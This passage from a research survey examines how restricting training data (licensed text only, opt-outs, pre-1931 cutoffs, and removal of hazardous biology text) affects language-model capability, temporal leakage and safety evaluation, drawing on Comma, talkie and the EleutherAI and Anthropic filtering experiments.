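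"Competitive" here means roughly equal, on average, to models that other developers released in 2023 and 2024 with the same budget. The licence rule may still have reduced capability. Kandpal and colleagues worked in 2025, with better filters and a better understanding of how to weight sources than the makers of Llama 1 had, and those improvements may have offset some of the loss from using only licensed text. Measuring that loss would require training a seven-billion-parameter model on unlicensed text with 2025 methods and the same number of tokens, one or two trillion. Comparisons of this kind at 1.7 billion parameters showed a loss, so there is probably one at seven billion too, though its size is unknown.

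The gap between Comma v0.1-2T and Qwen3 8B, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, is far larger, at 27 points on MMLU and 50 on HumanEval. Qwen3 8B is only slightly bigger but was trained on 18 times as many tokens. Kandpal and colleagues include it as a reference point and say that no reliable comparison is possible between models trained on such different amounts of data. The licence rule doesn't explain the whole gap, since a model trained on two trillion tokens without that rule would also score below Qwen3. But a developer who keeps to licensed text can't simply train on as many tokens as Qwen3, because there isn't enough licensed text.

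### How much text there is, and what rereading it is worth

The filtered Common Pile holds about 460 billion unique tokens, assuming the four bytes per token that the team's figures imply. Matching the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would take about 78 passes through it. The supply is growing, but the amount of text used to train models has grown much faster.

Developers can stretch a small corpus by training on it repeatedly, and each full pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much the repetition helps. They found that repeated data is almost as useful as new data for up to about four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with an error only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

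To describe what happens beyond that, the team assumed that a text loses a fixed fraction δ of its value with every repeat. The first repeat is then worth 1 − δ of a fresh reading, the second (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding these up and simplifying gives

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have taught the model as much. R\* stands for (1 − δ)/δ and controls how fast the value fades. The team estimated it from 182 training runs at 15.39, which makes δ about 6 per cent.

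Comma v0.1-2T was trained on some sources 16 times. The one-trillion-token recipe uses them six times in its main phase and twice more in a final phase on high-quality text, and the larger run doubled both. R, the number of repeats after the first pass, is therefore 15, so R/R\* is 0.975 and e^(−0.975) is 0.377. The repeats are worth 15.39 × (1 − 0.377), or 9.6, passes over fresh text of the same size. With the first pass, the total is about 10.6. The sixteenth pass adds only about 0.4, and further passes could never bring the total above 16.4.

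The sources that Comma v0.1-2T was trained on 16 times are small, such as textbooks, open-access books and news, and make up about 1 per cent of the filtered text. But roughly three-quarters of its training tokens came from sources used at least 12 times, and by the same formula, 12 passes over a source are equivalent to about nine times its length in fresh text. Applied source by source, the formula makes the model's two trillion training tokens equivalent to roughly 1.6 trillion fresh ones. The second trillion tokens still raised the average score by 2.7 points. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have done better.

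The formula also implies that the whole corpus of 460 billion tokens can never be worth more than about 7.5 trillion fresh tokens, however many times it is repeated. That is about a fifth of Qwen3's training data. The figure is an extrapolation, and a generous one, because it assumes a patent is as useful as a textbook.

In their main text, Muennighoff and colleagues say that text loses 1 − 1/R\* of its value with each repeat, which would be 94 per cent, but the derivation in their appendix shows that this is roughly the share it keeps. They also call R\* a "half-life", although the value of a further repeat halves after about 11 repeats, not 15. More seriously, the estimate depends on the form of the equation. When they fitted the exact sum instead of the simplified version, the loss per repeat came out at about 1 per cent instead of 6, and the fit was slightly better. On that version, 16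 readings of the same text are worth nearly 15 readings of new text. They preferred the simplified equation because it is easier to interpret.

Newer measurements suggest the opposite. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text instead of relying on a fitted formula. They found that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the total number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. For Comma v0.1-2T, D/N is about 286, which puts the halfway point at 10.5 epochs. Sixteen readings of its corpus would then be worth less than fresh text 8.5 times the size of the corpus.

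Chai and Xiong also found that repetition can do harm. In about a quarter of the repeated runs where they could make the comparison, the model ended with a higher error than after a single pass over the same text. The 2023 formula can't produce this result. Concentrating the repeats on a small part of the corpus increased the harm, and Comma v0.1-2T was trained in a similar way, with 16 passes over textbooks and one pass over only half of the patents. But the models behind Chai and Xiong's formula had at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to a model with seven billion is a long extrapolation. The estimates for 16 passes therefore range from under 8.5 to almost 15, with the standard formula in the middle.

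Licensed corpora include a large amount of computer code, most of which the Common Pile team filtered out. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into a limited supply of English could double the effective amount of training text, even when they tested the model only on natural language. Adding code would ease the shortage of tokens, but the model still wouldn't learn from it what people write in blogs.

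### Filling the gap with text from other models

Another way to get more text is to have existing models write it. Nguyen and colleagues built MixtureVitae, a 211-billion-token corpus that combines openly licensed text, government documents and other material they consider low-risk with a large amount of machine-written instructions, reasoning and mathematics. In the 300-billion-token comparison, MixtureVitae scored 56 per cent, one point behind FineWeb-Edu and six ahead of the Comma mixture. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, it scored 53 per cent, compared with 6 for the Comma model and 2 for the Common Corpus model.

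MixtureVitae's gain comes mainly from its instruction and mathematics data, so it is weaker evidence than Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a licence rule need not reduce capability. In their shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, removing that data cut the GSM8K score from 47 per cent to 3, while removing the web text cut it only to 41. Nezhurina and colleagues add that MixtureVitae caught up with FineWeb-Edu almost entirely through its scores on MMLU and CommonSenseQA, two tests on which familiarity with instructions and reasoning helps. FineWeb-Edu still leads on the other nine tests, by 64 per cent to 59.

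The instruction data comes from permissively licensed models, but the text those models were trained on may not have been licensed. One of the collections in MixtureVitae, for example, consists of output from Microsoft's Phi-3. Abilities that such a model learned from unlicensed text can pass into the new corpus through its answers. MixtureVitae also has looser rules for web pages, and includes some because their text contains a licence phrase, which the Common Pile team had found to be unreliable evidence. So the result shows that a developer can recover most of the lost performance with help from other models, but not whether licensed human writing alone would be enough.

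### The cost of honouring opt-outs

A developer who removes only the sites that have refused AI crawlers loses far less text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One used all of FineWeb-Edu, and the other used a version without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, which was 8 per cent smaller. On ten tests of general knowledge, the first model averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8 per cent. The restricted model's small lead comes from a single test, on which it happened to score five points higher, so the result is best read as no difference.

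The team then removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4 per cent of the tokens, and the average hardly moved, at 42.6. The model didn't do noticeably worse even on questions about current affairs. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish news stories or repeat the facts in them.

The team did find losses in narrower areas. The restricted model was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting statements altered to mislead. It also did worse on medicine, because several large medical sites had opted out. To measure this effect, the team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the excluded medical pages. On a test drawn from biomedical research papers, the model scored 63.0 per cent with those pages and 61.4 without them. On a set of questions about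 health and science, it scored 46.9 with them and 44.5 without. In an earlier trial with much less training, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results don't transfer to licensed corpora, because the opt-out rule kept 92 per cent of the text, while a licence rule discards nearly all of the ordinary web. The two main models were also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment tested the effect of losing certain sites, not of training on less text. Fan and colleagues warn that the loss in capability could grow if more sites opt out, or if larger models depend more on the missing text.

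Apertus, the Swiss model trained under such a rule, shows that enough text remains to train a large model. It has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as Comma v0.1-2T. According to *Apertus*, the rule removed more text in English than in other languages, and websites refused OpenAI's crawler more often than any other. Measuring how much the rule reduced Apertus's capability would require a second model of the same size trained without it, so the small models that Fan and colleagues compared remain the best guide.

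### What nobody has measured

No published experiment has tested a licence rule close to the scale of current leading models. The largest models trained under such a rule with detailed scores are the Comma models, which have seven billion parameters and were trained on at most two trillion tokens. The project doesn't seem to have released a successor as of December 2026. Any estimate of the capability lost at the frontier is therefore inferred from small models and from formulas for the effect of repeating training data. Both suggest that the loss grows with scale, but the formulas disagree about how fast, and none of them accounts for developers buying text or finding new licensed sources.

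Long tasks are also untested. The scores above come from multiple-choice questions, short programs and arithmetic problems, which were already old tests when the Comma models appeared. Developers now use models as agents that work for hours with tools and little supervision. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models can handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours. It is unclear from these scores whether a shortage of everyday text would matter little for an agent that writes software and can look things up, or would leave it poor at understanding what people want.

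Post-training is another gap. Common Pile's model page, *Comma v0.1-2T*, describes the model as a base model for fine-tuning, and *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025), a paper on editing code, notes that Comma v0.1-1T isn't tuned to follow instructions. To turn either into an assistant, a developer needs many examples of good answers, and today the cheap source is another model, usually one trained on unlicensed text. The developer could instead pay people to write the examples, or train on problems whose answers a program can check. Arithmetic performance fell sharply when Nguyen and colleagues removed their instruction data, which suggests that the choice could matter a great deal. A fair test would post-train a Comma model on only licensed human examples and checkable problems, then compare it with a copy that had also learned from another model's answers.

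## Models trained only on text written before a cutoff date

A date rule excludes more than a licence rule, because it removes every later fact and nearly all modern prose. People who train vintage models want this, because it keeps modern tests and nearly all mention of computers out of the corpus. Both advantages depend on the text being dated correctly and on how the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation.

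### How talkie was made

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present what they believe is the largest vintage model so far. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published up to then. They did not release the corpus. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, noted at the model's release in April 2026 that it came under a permissive software licence and hoped the training data would be released too.

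Library catalogues often misdate documents, so the team also built a classifier to filter the corpus by its text. The classifier used n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words, to spot documents containing phrases that would be out of place before 1931.

Ready-made conversational training examples would have taught the model present-day facts and manners, so the team extracted questions and answers from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. An encyclopedia entry is easy to turn into a question about its heading.

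Those examples weren't enough to make talkie follow instructions well. In the next stage, talkie answered a range of prompts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training made the preferred ones more probable. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, the team had talkie converse with another Claude model, Opus 4.6, and fine-tuned talkie on the best conversations.

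### Talkie and its modern twin

To measure the effect of training on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus, using the same architecture and amount of computation. On standard tests, talkie scores lower than the twin on average. It comes close in language understanding and numeracy, and the clearest gap is in knowledge. Removing the knowledge questions that were unanswerable in 1930 roughly halves the gap.

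The team suspects that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Unfamiliar prose is another likely cause. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Language Model from 1913* using HellaSwag, the everyday-activities test on which licensed-text models also did badly. They removed questions about modern subjects, then had Claude rewrite some of the remaining ones in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for talkie, their own model TypewriterLM, and two models trained on modern text.

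| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original test | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Changing the topics made little difference, but rewriting the questions in older prose cut Qwen's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than two, nearly all because Qwen did worse. A modern model imitated the older prose, and the rewriting may have changed the questions' difficulty in other ways. Still, a vintage model's low score on a modern test seems to reflect the test's language as well as the model's ability.

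Talkie does better than its twin on text from talkie's own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 866 questions based on 187 works published between 1831 and 1930. It compared the probability each model assigned to the genuine period answer with the probability it assigned to wrong or anachronistic answers. Talkie favoured the genuine answer in 39.5 per cent of fill-in-the-gap questions, against 18.2 for the twin, and in 44.0 per cent of questions on knowledge and inference, against 34.1. The twin does badly partly because a model trained on the web assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer when it has modern phrasing.

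The result changes when the models have to write their own answers. The conversational version of talkie scored 6 per cent on gap-filling and 23 on knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93 and 96. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested decade more closely. A developer who only wants convincing old prose therefore doesn't need a restricted corpus, but the restriction matters when later knowledge has to be absent. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

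Comparing talkie with its modern twin doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff date. Their training texts differ in genre and print quality as well as age, so the performance gap between the two models reflects all of these differences together. Yakura and colleagues observe that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff.

### What scanning does to old text

Everything in talkie's corpus began on paper, and much of it contains errors from optical character recognition. In its copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "the people" appears as "^he people" and the Emerald City as the "Emerald Cit4". To measure the effect of these errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results of 63 tests. Raw machine transcription gave 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of human transcription. Simple cleaning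 with text-matching patterns raised that to about 70 per cent. These percentages are best treated as rough, because the team describes the measure both as learning efficiency and as performance for a given amount of computation, which aren't quite the same.

Newer transcription software built on language models makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts. The Common Corpus team could repair its scans with a model based on Llama 3, but a project limited to text from before a cutoff date would risk adding later information to its training data if it did the same. Levine and colleagues are instead building a transcription system for historical text and plan to retranscribe their whole corpus with it.

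Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard Library books whose recognition quality scored above 92, which helps to explain why their corpus is about a fifth the size of talkie's. The choice to discard bad scans is harder in languages with less surviving text. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and corrected a sample by hand. Where the text was legible, only 0.68 per cent of characters were wrong, but 45 per cent of the sampled passages could not be corrected.

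Cleaning can also remove good material. Kocur dropped lines in which too few words contained only letters, because such lines are usually garbled. Tables and price lists also fail this test, and the dropped lines contained about half of all the digits in the scanned text.

### Writing Python without having seen any

Because talkie's corpus ends before digital computers existed, the team could test whether a model can learn programming from a handful of examples. They tested pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises on which the Comma models did well. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as demonstrations. Each model had 100 attempts at each exercise, and one correct attempt counted as success.

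The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that includes code. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single line, such as one adding two inputs, or a small edit of something in the prompt. In the most impressive success, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus.

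Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that makes a hundred near-copies will sometimes change the right symbol by luck. Counting how often talkie made this change would help distinguish the two explanations.

The broader result is better supported: models with no code in their corpus learned enough from a prompt to write a few working programs. The share of problems they solved rose slowly but steadily with training compute. A modern model whose developer has filtered out a dangerous subject could similarly learn about it from examples supplied by a user. The ability is slight at talkie's scale, and the experiment gives little indication of how large it would be in a much stronger model.

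### How later text gets in

Temporal leakage occurs when text or knowledge from after the cutoff date gets into a model. It usually happens because a catalogue gives a modern document an old date, or because an old book includes an introduction or footnotes from a later edition.

Some text from after the cutoff got past talkie's filter. When the team asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws but gave the wrong year for two of them. A smaller, seven-billion-parameter version had already shown knowledge of his presidency. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

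Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to particular volumes. Its training text is supposed to stop at 1913, but the model gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, and an early version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were a government series on mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue's main date for a continuing series can be the year of the first volume, so a volume from the 1960s or later may be mistaken for an eighteenth-century document. Talkie's developers also drew on the work of the group that released the Harvard books, so the same fault may have caused some of talkie's leaks, though nobody has shown this.

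Checking a text's wording instead of its date also causes errors. Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments due until 1968, and an encyclopedia in which the software had misread 1289 as 1989. "Stalin" was an ordinary surname in the Polish press of 1914. These checks also miss any modern book that contains no modern vocabulary. Kocur therefore looked up where doubtful scans had come from, and found 13 from a lending collection of modern editions that could not be identified from their catalogue dates. After training, Kocur checked the literary works again and found late translations, including volumes of Proust from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus is later text from that one library.

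Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by asking several models about 1,744 historical events. Under their strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The conversational version of talkie met it for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. Without the requirement for a year, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. The better-scoring version of TypewriterLM met the strict standard for 6.2 per cent of earlier events and 0.1 per cent of later ones.

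These rates probably understate the leakage. A model that can recall only a third of the events its corpus was meant to cover will also fail to recall much of what leaked in. In an earlier run of the same test, talkie correctly said that the New Deal began in 1933, but the final run missed this. Luo and colleagues expect the problem to grow with scale. A quiz about events also can't detect social attitudes from after the cutoff.

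Talkie's conversational training also introduced modern influence. Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from Claude inevitably made the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, the seven-billion-parameter version answered in the style of internet list articles. A filter for modern facts wouldn't have prevented that, and a teacher model can pass on traits that are much harder to notice than this style. Yakura and colleagues add that later information can enter through the prompt, a search tool or a safety filter, so researchers have to test the whole system that people will use as well as the base model.

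### Other ways to hold the line

TypewriterLM is one of three other projects that show different ways of enforcing a cutoff.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 | 260 | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 54 | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 | 80 | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| ChronoGPT | about 1.5 | 70 | every year from 1999 to 2024 |

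Luo and colleagues put most of their effort into conversational training. They argue that removing modern facts from example answers isn't enough, because the phrasing stays modern. Each answer TypewriterLM trained on came from a passage written before 1914 and could contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Claude wrote questions to go with the first thousand answers, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for another 287,860 answers.

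Modern models still ranked the first answers and screened the later pairs, so they influenced which examples TypewriterLM learned from but had little effect on their wording. This strictness doesn't seem to have hurt performance much. On 263 prompts that suit a historical model, the version trained on the larger set followed instructions about as well as talkie on three of four measures. It recalls far fewer historical facts than talkie, but it is also smaller and was trained on much less text.

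Ranke-4B comes from a team of economic historians. Luo and colleagues describe it as a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers can use these to compare, for example, a model whose text stops before the First World War with one whose text covers it.

The ChronoGPT models address a problem in finance. An ordinary model asked to predict stock prices in 2010 from that year's headlines may already have absorbed what happened next. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, avoid this by starting from a separate base model for each year, trained on archived web pages, news and scientific papers with recorded publication dates. For conversational training they used public examples, some of them written by GPT-3. They had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept only those it rated, with the highest confidence on its scale, as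 needing no knowledge from after 1999. Luo and colleagues consider this kind of fact filter insufficient, although modern style matters less for a cutoff in 1999 than for one in 1913.

None of the ChronoGPT models correctly named a president elected after its training cutoff or completed a sentence about an event after it. He et al. interpret this as no evidence of leakage. But they tested only six elections and six events, of which at most eleven came after any one model's cutoff. A model that could answer one in a hundred questions about the future would still miss all eleven about 90% of the time. The events were very famous, so leaks about them would be easier to detect than most.

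The series also gives some idea of how much a recent cutoff reduces answer quality. An automatic judge compared the models' answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a slightly larger model trained on 31 times as much text. It rated the 1999 model's answer better 12.6 per cent of the time and the 2024 model's 16.8 per cent. Since even the 2024 model's answers were rarely rated better, most of the deficit probably comes from the small corpus and little from the missing years.

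### What vintage models offer safety research

Researchers have tried using vintage models mostly for testing without contamination. Levine and colleagues call these models "contamination-free by construction", but that is too strong, because text about the United Nations from after the cutoff leaked into one model's training data. The claim is reasonable for the Python experiment, because a leak would matter only if it contained computer code, perhaps from a late volume of a long-running journal.

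He et al. used ChronoGPT to estimate how much of other models' apparent foresight could be hindsight. They had it classify company news as favourable or unfavourable, then simulated trading shares on those classifications. The trades had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for the best modern model they tried. At least 54 per cent of the modern model's Sharpe ratio can therefore be achieved without knowledge of the future. The rest could come from hindsight or from the modern model being more capable.

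Levine and colleagues have also made a first attempt to measure how well talkie anticipates the future. They calculated its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* by adding up −log₂ p over the tokens of each description, where p is the probability talkie assigned to the token, and dividing by the description's length in bytes. Surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The team also wants to know whether a vintage model could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, but it hasn't reported an attempt.

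Experiments like these can show how language models generalise beyond their training text, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular frontier model has memorised a safety test, because that model was trained on a different corpus.

A vintage model could also serve as a control in research on whether text about AI shapes a model's behavior, since talkie's base model was trained on almost no such text. The conversational version is a much poorer control because Claude judged its answers and supplied half of its practice conversations. TypewriterLM would be better in that respect. Neither project has reported such an experiment, and it would be difficult with current models. Yakura and colleagues kept their study to short, structured tasks partly because talkie is less coherent than frontier models in long conversations.

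The third proposed use is to test whether findings about "language models" are actually findings about the web. Levine and colleagues observe that nearly all modern models descend from the web, either directly or through text that other models generated, so a model trained on something else would help to tell the two apart. talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the twin for controlled comparisons of this kind. The published comparisons cover test scores and the probability of period answers, but not character or behaviour.

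The character traits researchers have observed in talkie are mostly the prejudices of its period. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, describes the model as exclusionary, racist and sexist. It reports an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious methodological and historical distortions. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can produce offensive text. Kocur's Polish models produce antisemitic statements.

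Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment on this difference in moral outlook. They had 240 people converse with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts, for example on a married woman taking a paid job. Before and after, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among those who talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Talkie's verdicts evidently differ enough from a modern model's to change people's view of the past. The corpus may not be the only cause, because GPT-5.5 is also far more capable and had different conversational training. Comparing talkie with the twin would better isolate the effect of the corpus, but the twin would first need the same conversational training as talkie.

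A stronger vintage model would make most of these studies more informative. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September they still described it as a plan on the project's website, and they seem not to have released it by December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

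## Removing hazardous subject matter before training

A licence rule doesn't keep dangerous science out of a corpus, and the Common Pile contains many patents and biomedical papers. For its *Deep Ignorance* experiments, EleutherAI needed an unfiltered model that knew enough of the biology that worries safety researchers for filtering to make a difference. It therefore raised the share of scientific text in the last part of training. PeS2o, a collection of papers that the Common Pile also draws on, made up 23 per cent of that text. The Common Pile's builders gave the openly licensed part of peS2o a similar weight for unrelated reasons.

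In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used biomedical papers from the Common Pile, a licensed corpus, as a source of text on a subject they wanted to keep out of their models. A developer who is worried about misuse of a model trained on a licensed corpus therefore also needs to filter the corpus by subject. The filter has to separate the forget domain, the knowledge the model should lack, from the retain domain, the knowledge it should keep. In biology the two domains share most of their vocabulary, because vaccine developers study the same organisms that other people might misuse.

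### A keyword list, then a classifier

EleutherAI's filter begins with a list of specialised terms. The team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract them from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk, then asked it whether each term, on its own, pointed to such a risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A program searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. This step takes very little compute because it needs no AI model, and it cleared 91.58 per cent of the 410 million documents in the main corpus.

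The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to the forget domain. Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, so a classifier trained only on them might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. To prevent this, the team had a model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages labelled by Llama.

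EleutherAI used a very low threshold, removing a document if the classifier gave any part of it a probability above 0.0105. The keyword list alone would have removed 9.36 per cent of documents from the text for the last part of training. Adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96 per cent, and a threshold of 0.5 would have reduced it to 2.02 per cent.

For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the team filtered the data for its two main filtered models with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents, or about 35 million. For the final 50 billion tokens, one model continued with the list alone and the other added the classifier. Both had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in total, the same as an unfiltered model built for comparison. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a small part of their text twice.

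Filtering added at most 0.83 per cent to the computation used in training. The most demanding version, with the classifier running throughout, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, against 3.14 × 10²² for the training run. About half of the filtering computation went on generating the rewritten papers, which a developer would only have to do once. Correcting a filtering mistake properly takes much more computation than the filter, because the model has to be trained again. Each of EleutherAI's training runs took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

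A good filter also produces a concentrated collection of the text its makers consider dangerous. EleutherAI published its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out.

### What EleutherAI's models lost and kept

The team measured the forget domain with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, while random guessing among the four options would score 25. The team therefore showed three larger models the options without the questions, and discarded the 32 per cent of questions that all three still answered correctly. They also built a version in which the model calculates the probability of each answer without seeing the other options, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

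The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
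| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Random guessing | | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | about 0 | 25 |

The filtered models all scored about as well as chance when they couldn't compare the answer options, but 9 to 12 points above chance when they could. Some of those extra points may reflect real knowledge that got past the filter. But a model with a general grasp of biology can also eliminate implausible options, and EleutherAI suspects that this kind of shortcut explains some of its multiple-choice results. The team ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored below the unfiltered one only because the filter had removed so many exam-style texts that they were unused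 to the format. It trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

Outside biology, the filter did not measurably lower scores. The model that used the classifier in the final phase averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered one, but that lead comes entirely from LAMBADA, where scores are erratic. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1 per cent in one place and 51.9 in another. The mean of the other three tests is 59.0 for the unfiltered model, 59.2 for the model with the classifier and 58.3 for the one that used only keywords.

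It is less clear how much filtering harms useful knowledge within biology. A sample of the keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which all appear in plenty of harmless writing. EleutherAI's claim that it saw no degradation covers only abilities unrelated to the filtered subject. EleutherAI also tested school and university biology, but left virology and medical genetics out of that measure because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. A doctor or public-health worker would want a model to know those subjects, but the overlap makes it hard to test whether a filter has spared them.

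EleutherAI also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert errors into the risk-related papers, then added the altered papers to the final phase of training. They expected this to lower WMDP-Bio scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that any text that resembles writing on the subject, even if it is wrong, makes a model better at guessing.

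### A threshold that can move

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used a classifier to score every document without first screening by keyword. The developer then chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

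The team tried six ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list of hazardous entities. One of the more elaborate methods flagged a document if a model trained on hazardous text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. Another gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of the forbidden material and asked it to judge each document, but running a model that large over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute. For the main experiment, the team used a much smaller language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

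They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. Any difference in score should therefore come from what the filter removed, not from a shortage of text.

Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced performance on hazardous questions by 33 per cent. The raw score fell from 33.7 per cent to 30.8, which is only 2.9 points. The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25 per cent that a model would get by guessing:

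- without the filter, 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with the filter, 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- share of the advantage that remains, 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, so the reduction is 33 per cent

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since random guessing scores 25. But it leaves a small number to divide by, which magnifies any measurement error. If the ±0.4 margin on each score is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 44 per cent. The unfiltered model also scored only slightly above chance, so the experiment can't show how much the filter would lower the score of a model that did well on the subject.

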